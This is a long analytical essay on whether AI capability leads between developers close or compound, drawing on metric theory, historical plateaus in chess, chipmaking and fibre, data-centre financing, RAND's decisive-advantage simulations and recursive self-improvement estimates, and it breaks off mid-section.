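*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the first paper, limits the original conclusion to certain ways of measuring performance.

A thought experiment compares two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. She can't get more than 100% of it correct, so as models improve, a more expensive one makes less and less difference to her. The second wants to hand over the longest task the AI can complete with an acceptable risk of failure. Task length has no maximum, so he keeps benefiting from larger models.

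The paper works through the example with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. It assumes that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months, and that developers with fixed budgets follow the same path at 55% of the speed. The constants in its published code give these values:

| | Start of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
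|---|---|---|
| Success on a four-hour task, fixed budget | 65% | 97% |
| Success on a four-hour task, frontier | 98% | 99.99% |
| Time horizon, fixed budget | 8 hours | 217 hours |
| Time horizon, frontier | 318 hours | 121,000 hours |

Both engineers are using the same two models, but they measure the gap differently. It falls from 32 percentage points to three by the first engineer's measure, but grows from about 310 hours to over 120,000, or roughly 60 years of full-time work, by the second's. The paper presents its curves as stylised estimates, so the 120,000-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally.

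The two measures are linked through the error rate. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, each of which fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task that a model completes with probability *q* then has

*n* = ln *q* / ln(1 − ε)

steps, or about −ln *q* / ε when ε is small. With *q* at 50%, a model that fails on 2% of steps can manage 34 steps, and one that fails on 1% can manage 69. Cut both error rates tenfold, and the models manage 346 and 693. The gap in error rates is now a tenth of what it was, while the gap in length is ten times as large.

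### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues turn this into a general rule. They consider any measure *P*(*C*) that rises smoothly with compute, or at least never falls. One developer's compute grows as *a*^*t*, and the other's grows faster, as *b*^*t*. The measure is "meek" if

*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀) → 0

as *t* increases, for every *b* > *a* > 1 and every starting point *C*₀. Otherwise it is "mighty".

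The gap between large and small developers eventually closes on any bounded measure of performance, because both approach the same upper limit. On an unbounded measure, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute, provided that this growth is reasonably regular.

The double logarithm follows from how the two budgets grow. Taking the logarithm of each developer's compute gives *t* ln *a* + ln *C*₀ and *t* ln *b* + ln *C*₀. The difference between these keeps growing, but their ratio approaches ln *b* / ln *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio into a difference, which approaches the constant ln(ln *b* / ln *a*). If a measure grows exactly as log log *C*, the gap between the developers therefore settles at this constant, which would be about 0.66 with the growth rates from *Meek Models*.

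Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log *C*, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute (*C*) rises a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations.

| How the measure grows | Gap in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a maximum | Closes | Test scores |
| As log log *C* | Settles at a constant | The boundary case |
| As log *C* | Grows by a constant amount each year | Number of nines in a reliability of 99.9…% |
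| As a power of *C* | Grows faster and faster | Length of task completed |

The same ability can often appear in more than one row of the table. In the first engineer's entries for 2035, success rates of 97% and 99.99% look close, but the cheaper model fails 300 times as often. The difference hardly matters if she reviews the code, but it is serious if the AI is running a payment system.

Similarly, chess engines can keep getting stronger with more compute, but one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. Engines that beat the best humans are therefore available to everyone, though the larger computer still has an advantage when engines play each other.

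The forecast therefore depends largely on the choice of measure, which also affects the case for chip controls. Fogelson and colleagues argue that controls can maintain a lasting gap when an unbounded measure captures what matters, but only delay a rival when a bounded one does. Developers with small budgets would eventually reach a fixed dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. By contrast, the number of targets that someone can attack at once has no upper limit.

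The framework can't represent contests such as lawsuits, where a marginally better model may win everything, because the reward there depends on everyone's performance.

Fogelson and colleagues expect advanced AI to be concentrated in some fields and widespread in others, which seems right for its uses. Companies that want AI to handle invoices or customer questions mostly need a system that is good enough for the task. Armies and research laboratories more often benefit from any further improvement, so performance measures with no upper limit are probably the better guide to who holds power over others.

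### Two premises that could fail

The formula assumes that everyone shares algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year. If small developers' algorithms improved only that fast, the gap would peak at 0.37 after 4.3 years and still be about 0.25 after ten years, wider than the original peak. Fogelson and colleagues point out that bounded measures still converge eventually, as long as some progress reaches everyone, but a delay of many years may be all a leader needs.

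Anthropic gave some evidence of such secrecy in November 2026, when it let METR publish a study of Anthropic's research but removed many details. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the company's progress would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". By his account, then, others could use the methods he wants to protect. However, the formula also leaves out distillation, which helps followers.

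The second premise is a fixed data distribution, meaning that both developers learn to predict the same kind of human text. That shared distribution sets the floor on loss that both approach. A leader that buys exclusive data could learn things that would not show up when comparing losses on ordinary text.

Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, weakens that premise further, because the model learns from its own successful attempts and isn't limited to imitating human writing. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument applies to such training. The returns to this training may still diminish. In games, players with more compute can pull ahead for a long time, until they approach perfect play. But nobody knows where a similar limit lies for scientific research or software engineering, or whether there is one that matters in practice.

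### Whether progress is slowing

The best models show no sign of a technical plateau. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's trend showed that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The top score went from 137 for o1-mini to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By November 2026, the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index.

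The index also shows that developers can switch to another method when one approach slows down. Models that don't use reasoning improved by only 6 points a year over the same period, so someone who looked only at them could reasonably have predicted a plateau. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. Two straight lines fitted these three best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Part of the difference may be that leading developers put most of their effort into reasoning models.

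Ho and colleagues found that ability on this index rises with the logarithm of compute, so Fogelson and colleagues' rule gives no reason to expect convergence on it. There has been none so far, and open-weight models have trailed by 8 points on average since January 2026, about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. This is only a loose test of the theory, because the developers of these models have raised their budgets and learned from the leaders' models.

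Progress inside Anthropic appears to have sped up. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates an overall speed-up of about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

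This result warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't examine it properly. The faster trend also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the released models alone are consistent with one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. Still, even the lower end of METR's range is an acceleration, which makes a technical ceiling in 2026 very unlikely.

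Spending growth shows no sign of stopping either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Revenue pays for the next generation of chips, and investors would have less reason to fund that generation if customers stopped paying for better models.

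### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts have underestimated progress. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. METR now sees no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

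According to thezvi, a simple extrapolation of METR's result suggests that AI systems could be developing their successors without human help within a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, also considers less dramatic outcomes. Progress could slow significantly in 2026 or 2027, or models could reach the top of today's tests without matching people's general ability. It argues that companies can't keep increasing chip purchases at the current rate for much more than a few years.

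Of the four kinds of plateau, a halt in spending growth looks the most likely before the end of the decade, because revenue can't grow eightfold a year for long and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But it is one of the less helpful kinds for small developers, because it would come after the years in which the leaders' budgets had grown fastest. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would then remain 2.6 to 4.8 years behind, depending on how quickly algorithms improve, until it found more money or better methods of its own.

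## What plateaus did to ownership in other technologies

Computer chess, advanced chipmaking and long-distance fibre all reached some kind of plateau, but ownership changed differently in each. Chess programs that beat the best humans became available to almost everyone, while the number of firms making the most advanced chips fell to about three. After investment in fibre fell, owners sold their networks cheaply, mostly to large companies. Comparing the three helps predict who would own AI data centres if investment in them fell.

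### Superhuman chess on a phone

In 1997 it took a specialised IBM machine, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. By 2006 programs on ordinary desktop computers were convincingly beating strong human players. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program using the HIARCS engine on an HTC phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires ahead of several grandmasters, with nine wins and a draw (ChessBase, *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires*, 2009).

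The engine maker's own page, HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, gives the phone a performance rating of 2938, higher than Kasparov's best rating. That comparison is too generous. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, someone who scores 95% performs

400 × log₁₀(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 511 points

above the average opponent. The phone's opponents therefore averaged about 2430, far below Kasparov, and one more draw in place of a win would have cut its performance by almost 130 points. Still, phones have since become strong enough to beat any human.

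Who owned the best chess program stopped mattering to most users because faster processors and better software kept making superhuman play cheaper, and because a player who wants an opponent or an analyst needs only a program stronger than any human. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is free, and few people have much to gain from beating other engines.

### Three firms at the leading edge of chipmaking

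The number of transistors on a chip used to double about every two years, but progress has slowed while costs have risen, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing*. The investment and skill required have driven out all but three makers of the most advanced logic chips, according to van Gerven's *The wars at the leading edge have begun*. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* names them as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, all racing to introduce 2-nanometre chips. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres, though the name no longer matches any real dimension.

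The number of leading manufacturers fell because each new generation of chips has a large fixed cost, *F*, for research and factories, which a firm pays no matter how few chips it sells. Suppose customers pay the leading manufacturers a total of *M* above their running costs. Then at most *M*/*F* firms can recover their investment.

As an invented example, let *M* be $60 billion and *F* $5 billion, which leaves room for 12 firms. If *M* grows 1.3-fold with each generation and *F* grows 1.7-fold, the market has room for five firms after three generations and three after five. These counts assume that the firms share the market equally. In practice, customers who compete on speed and power use prefer the best manufacturer, so a firm that arrives late pays the full cost and gets few of the orders.

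If customers had stopped paying for improvements, rising costs would not have had this effect, because the leaders would have had no reason to build the next generation and others could have caught up. Something like this happens with older chips. EmbeddedRelated describes successful manufacturers that buy second-hand factories. Goldberg, a consultant, cites data showing that over 90% of the world's chip capacity is at 10 nanometres or above. But that figure measures capacity rather than revenue, and the leading AI chips come from the other 10% or less of capacity.

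Catching up at the leading edge is difficult even with government money. Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to make 2-nanometre chips, has raised $11.3 billion of the $32 billion it thinks it needs, according to SemiWiki. Chip design is much more open, but factory costs have long made it almost impossible for smaller companies to manufacture their own designs, according to Communications of the ACM.

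### Who bought the fibre

The telecoms crash began with a fall in investment, not a technical limit. In the five years after the United States opened its telecoms market in 1996, companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, they increased the total length of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

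| Network | Buyer | Price | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing, 2002 | Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia | $250 million for 61.5% | Cost over ten times as much to build |
| Asia Global Crossing | Group led by China Netcom | About $120 million, plus debt | Not known |
| Tyco Global Network, 2004 | VSNL, part of India's Tata Group | $130 million | Over $3 billion at the peak |

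Global Crossing's network had over 100,000 miles of fibre in 27 countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price* reports that other creditors were to get 32.5% of the company and shareholders nothing. Hong Kong-based Hutchison withdrew in 2003 during an American national-security review, and its Singaporean partner took the whole 61.5% stake. The US government could therefore influence who bought the network, even though its market price was very low.

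These sales spread ownership across countries. American carriers had lost their dominance of internet traffic by 2004, according to Taipei Times (2004), which lists German, Japanese, Australian, French and Mexican companies among those that had bought networks or expanded. Some buyers also wanted independence. On a network engineers' mailing list, a contributor signing as srs wrote that VSNL had controlled the Indian landing point of a cable owned by FLAG Telecom and sold little of its capacity to others. VSNL's rival Reliance bought FLAG, and VSNL then bought Tyco's network, so each company ended up with its own international cable system.

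The sales did much less for small companies. om.co's *The telecom survivors* mentions about six Silicon Valley investment firms that were interested in distressed networks but had bought nothing, while large Asian groups went ahead. In the United States, CRN's *The Collapse of the Telco* describes competition collapsing in several markets, with the regional Bell companies, the former local monopolies, as the strongest survivors. Two of their successors later bought the big long-distance carriers, with SBC taking over AT&T in 2005 and Verizon taking over MCI in 2006. NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean* draws a parallel with the telegraph industry, which also consolidated after overbuilding in the nineteenth century.

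### What made the difference

| | Chess | Leading-edge chips | Fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cost of reaching the plateau keep falling? | Yes | No, it rises | Yes, after the crash |
| Does being slightly better still pay? | Rarely | Yes | Less than low prices do |
| Who can buy distressed assets? | Hardly matters | Mostly makers of older chips | Large companies, many of them foreign |

A plateau spreads ownership most reliably when reaching it gets cheaper each year and newcomers have little need for anything better, as in chess. If being the best is still profitable but costs more each year, slower progress can drive out all but the richest firms. The fibre case also shows that cheap assets spread ownership only if newcomers can pay for them when prices are low. Credit is usually scarce then, which favours buyers with cash from other businesses.

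AI models resemble chess in the first respect but differ in the second for uses that have no practical ceiling. The data centres are more like the fibre networks, because companies are building them quickly and with a growing share of borrowed money.

### How companies pay for AI data centres

The five hyperscalers will invest about $772 billion in 2026, and analysts expect over $1 trillion in 2027, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of research by the rating agency Fitch. Fitch itself forecasts less for 2027 and expects AI investment to peak that year. Some of these companies now invest more than their operations bring in. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion, but the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026).

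Debt issued for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. In its November report on financial stability, the US Federal Reserve compared the boom with telecoms in the late 1990s. It also found that seven large technology companies had over $3 trillion in guarantees, contract commitments and leases that had not yet started. UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* notes that this figure does not discount payments due years from now, so it can't be compared directly with debt.

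### The case for a crash

The consultancy Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but it forecasts at most $3.6 trillion (IT-Online, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, 2026). Part of the gap is probably due to the 2030 cut-off, because chips installed that year will keep bringing in revenue afterwards. Owners could also earn less than 12% without going bankrupt. But Gartner doesn't expect them to reach 12% before the end of 2032, and by then many of today's chips will be obsolete.

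Another estimate, from the data company Credit Benchmark, is that AI revenue would need to rise from $180 billion to $3.7 trillion by 2032 to support a 10% return, or about 66% a year for six years. AI companies have recently grown faster than this, but the Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, some 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

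The weakest owners are the *neoclouds*, specialist companies that rent out AI chips and have little other income. CoreWeave, one of the largest, earned $207 million from operations in the third quarter but paid $846 million in net interest, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). Its customers have signed contracts worth $132.5 billion, but the Israeli business newspaper Globes reports that nearly $11 billion of its debt falls due in 2027.

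### The case against one

Hyperscalers' income from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services could cover AI losses for years. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly earnings by $323 billion, according to CFi.CN's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). However, those earnings are counted before depreciation, a major cost for anyone who owns fast-ageing chips. In the same article's forecast, the hyperscalers' free cash flow falls to minus $200 billion in 2027 before it recovers.

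Investors are still lending to the strongest companies. In November, Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* quoted a fund manager who said buyers wanted more AI bonds than the companies were selling.

Demand is the clearest difference from the telecoms boom. Much of the new fibre had no traffic to carry, while AI computing is still scarce. A technology executive told Kulp, in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, that customers who lose a provider would struggle to find capacity elsewhere. Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in warehouses, but The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* attributes this to a lack of power and other physical bottlenecks. Demand could still weaken, especially if much of it comes from AI companies that spend investors' money. Some of these companies buy computing or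 chips from the same cloud companies and chipmakers that invest in them.

### Strong and weak borrowers

The price of insurance against default shows how differently lenders view these companies. If insurance costs a fraction *s* of the debt each year and lenders recover a fraction *R* after a default, the implied chance of default within five years is roughly

1 − e^(−5*s* / (1 − *R*))

With *R* at 40%, a common assumption, the prices that *KI-Schulden* (2026) lists for late November give these results:

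| Borrower | Yearly cost of insurance | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 13.1% | 67% |
| SoftBank | 5.0% | 34% |
| Oracle | 3.6% | 26% |
| Alphabet | 0.9% | 8% |

The ranking is more trustworthy than these percentages, which are probably too high. Sellers of insurance charge for bearing risk as well as for expected losses, and a few trades can move the price. Kulp cites bank data that put the average neocloud's chance of default at 4.8% a year, or about 22% over five years.

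CoreWeave can borrow cheaply when a stronger company backs the loan. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded nearly 18% in early December, but lenders accepted about three percentage points above the benchmark rate on a $4.35 billion loan linked to its contract with Meta. CoreWeave owns the chips, but its ability to pay for more depends partly on a hyperscaler.

### Who would own the data centres after a crash

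Gartner expects over 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. Industry executives expect only seven to ten of the hundreds of neoclouds to survive, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. The chips and buildings of the rest would probably go to new owners and stay in use.

In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) expects the buyers to be companies that own power and have strong credit ratings. He argues that sites with a working electricity connection will hold their value much better than chips, and Amazon's full warehouses support this. H100 rental prices fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, or roughly a third a year. Fibre stays useful for decades, so a patient buyer could wait for demand to catch up, but a buyer of old AI chips has to use them quickly, which is easiest for a company that already has customers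 and power.

A crash would therefore probably concentrate ownership of chips. If the five hyperscalers bought a quarter of the AI compute that neither they nor China own, their share of the world total would rise from 71% to 77%. Nvidia could also gain influence, because it supports neoclouds with easier credit and leases, and chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as loan collateral.

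Foreign buyers are less likely to spread ownership than they were after the telecoms crash. The Chinese group that bought Asia Global Crossing would now need an American licence to move advanced chips to China, and an American national-security review could block its purchase of a data centre in the United States. Gulf and Asian investors could still buy, but the American government has some control over who uses the chips.

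Renting chips could become cheaper even as fewer companies own them. Suppose rental prices halve and a small developer can afford twice as much computing, while the leader is tied to its own chips and long contracts. The small developer's lag then shrinks by ln 2 / ln *g*, or three to six months for *g* between 14 and 4.2. The effect would fade as the leader's contracts expired, or as the surviving owners stopped building and prices recovered.

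Gartner's analysts disagree about the longer term. John Lovelock expects almost every AI market to end up with two dominant firms. His colleague David Smith predicts that customers will use more cloud providers and that the largest American ones will lose their dominance, partly because governments want local alternatives (IT Brew, *Say goodbye to cloud ‘super vendor’ supremacy*, 2026). Smith also expects at least one hyperscaler to need a financial bailout by 2028. A government that paid for the bailout could demand shares or a say over who gets the computing.

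## How a lead can grow until others cannot catch up

In the lag formula, the leader's advantage comes from its larger budget, and being ahead does not make it improve faster. If it did, followers would fall further behind each year, and a field with many strong competitors could become concentrated again. A better model can speed up research on its successor, earn revenue that buys more chips, and attract users whose work shows the developer where the model fails. The leader can also keep its best model for internal use, so that competitors cannot use or copy it.

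### When a gap feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models these effects for two competing blocs. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead keeps widening the gaps in productivity and income, and the follower has no realistic policy that would restore the balance in time to matter. The idea builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for world domination. Sytsma's version concerns only economic resources, not military power or the will to use it.

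The model tracks the gap in AI quality, *x*, and the gap in deployment, *z*, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does. Both are logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The leader starts with a temporary advantage lasting 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + β*z*

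d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + *bz*

Here *a* and *b* describe how each gap affects its own growth, and they are negative if copying and saturated markets tend to close it. β is how much deployment improves the technology, for instance through data from users, and ρ is how much better technology increases deployment. Both gaps eventually close if

*a* + *b* < 0 and *ab* > βρ

Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps still close, but more slowly. If they are both 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10% a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold lead then becomes fourfold after seven years and 16-fold after fourteen. Followers copy at the same rate in both cases, but in the second the leader learns from its users faster than followers can copy.

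When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its chips allow, so revenue matters more. Let μ be how strongly a gap in income increases the gap in hardware, and *c* how the hardware gap affects its own growth. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

βμ > *a*(*c* + μ)

With *a* and *c* at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, β has to exceed only 0.2 for a lead to grow. Sytsma chose 0.1 to represent wartime-like spending of 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The hyperscalers' $772 billion for 2026 is roughly 2.5% of American GDP, which would put μ at about 0.025 and require β to exceed 1.4. Sytsma considers only values of β from 0 to 1. At today's spending, the revenue loop therefore seems too weak to make a lead grow by itself, unless rivals copy and build more slowly than in this example.

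### What the simulations depend on

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded.

These results depend mostly on *a*. When *a* is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, and the lead always grows. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed a growing lead from the start.

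| | *a* above 0 | *a* below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations (approximate) | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Leader reaches a hundredfold income gap | 1,942 (78%) | 82 (5%) |
| Median time to reach it | about 10 years | about 14.5 years |
| Cases prevented by the follower's strongest response | 12% | 93% |

When *a* was below zero, the gap closed in more than half of the simulations. For anyone who doubts that AI can speed up its own development enough to raise *a* to zero or above, these results are evidence that leads usually shrink. Of the 82 exceptions, 80 depended on reinvesting income in hardware and two on learning from deployment alone.

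The upper limit for *a* is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters for AI quality and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it. On these figures, the gap widens by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies *a* by the size of the gap, so it matches that rate only when the gap is 1, or a 2.7-fold lead. At a hundredfold lead in quality, the same value of *a* would have the leader's technology improving ten times as much each year as the follower's. The model therefore probably makes extreme leads too easy to reach. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

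The strongest response in the table slows the leader's research and limits its hardware once the leader has five times the follower's income. If a follower can do this, most of the 82 leads are not decisive by Sytsma's definition. However, the United States is both the leader and the country best placed to withhold AI chips.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour in any task and that developers keep control of their systems. It is more useful for identifying what makes a lead grow than for estimating how likely it is to grow.

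### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines the part of the problem that matters most in Sytsma's simulations. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. The paper calls the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. Automating all of the research would not guarantee this, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

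- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold.

The paper puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates the gain in index points at 6.5. One more point would therefore have to raise research effort by

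1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

To estimate the actual increase, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain, which works out at

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9% per point

On these numbers, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

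The conclusion is sensitive to both inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to 7% and the loop already exceeds it. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold, and even a twofold gain implies only about 4% per point, which is below either threshold. The loop therefore probably falls short for now, but the gap is small enough that it may close within a year or two.

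Compute can slow the loop because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and running experiments takes the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Some improvements also have limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. The paper therefore predicts growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part becomes the bottleneck.

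A shortage of compute slows the leader's research but can still concentrate control of advanced AI. If anyone can rent an AI that does capable research, but few have the compute to run the experiments it proposes, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips.

A lead can also grow without a self-sustaining acceleration. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Each year, a competitor still moving at the old pace would fall behind by another year of its own progress. If the competitor sped up just as much, the lag in months would shrink.

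### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, mainly in *When AI builds itself* and in an index it introduced in September 2026. All figures in this table are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
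| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The economists' fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The 52-fold speed-up is more objective because it can be compared with human performance (a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up), but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic check.

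According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude works fully autonomously. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

Claude is weaker at choosing what to work on, though it may be improving. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety and measured progress between a known floor and ceiling. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

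OpenAI's main published figure is a 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding. This measures how much the company uses AI, not how much it gains from it. Together the figures are good evidence that both companies have changed how they work, but weaker evidence of a growing lead, because other developers can buy many of the same tools.

### Keeping the best model inside

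A developer that delays a model's release prevents competitors from using the same tools as its own staff. Anthropic's chart of code output separately marks the period when its staff had access to Mythos Preview before the model's release. During such a period, competitors must do their research with older models and can't distil the new one.

The economists' numbers give a rough estimate of this advantage. The best score on the Epoch index rises by about 14 points a year, so a three-month delay gives the developer a tool about 3.5 points better. At 9% per point, its research effort would be about 35% higher than that of a competitor with the same staff and chips. A six-month delay would make it about 80% higher. Both estimates are probably too high, because the 9% figure is likely too high.

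A developer that keeps its best model inside strengthens its research loop but weakens the other two, because the model earns no revenue and collects no data from outside users. It can avoid much of this loss by selling a slightly weaker model that is still better than anything competitors offer. It faces a similar choice with chips, since a chip that runs internal research agents can't serve customers at the same time. The developer can give research priority for years as long as investors make up for the lost revenue.

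### Copying, shortages and resistance

History suggests that rivals catch up. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. The top AI models were also close together in March 2026, when Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four American companies within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic's best model led DeepSeek's by 79 points, which on the Elo scale means voters would prefer Anthropic's only about 61% of the time.

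But models can draw closer in people's ratings of short answers while still differing greatly on long tasks. Stanford HAI also found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model had widened from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. A follower that matches the leader's model may still have far fewer chips to run it on, which is why Sytsma treats DeepSeek's success as evidence about capability, not about deployment or infrastructure.

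Limited supplies of energy and chips could stop the leader before its advantage becomes permanent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports, citing figures from The Economist, that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such limits help followers only if they slow the leader more than everyone else. A worldwide shortage of chips or electricity mostly protects the companies that already have both, but local opposition in the United States could help countries that build faster.

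Customers and governments also have reasons to avoid depending on one supplier, especially since the American order of June 2026. In Sytsma's simulations, other countries can exclude the leader through procurement rules and technical standards. Even the strongest exclusion prevented a hundredfold gap in under 1% of cases where AI research sped itself up, and in 19% of the others. The model has no third countries that could build an alternative together, so it may underestimate resistance. Still, refusing to buy from the leader does little to slow its internal research.

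A government could slow that research directly. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. President Trump rejected new rules in September, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A government that intervened might take control of the leading company instead of helping its competitors, which would concentrate control of advanced AI in a state rather than a firm.

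### How to recognise a compounding lead

A high level of automation at one company is not enough, because its competitors may be automating just as quickly. The evidence has to compare developers, and these observations would be the most informative:

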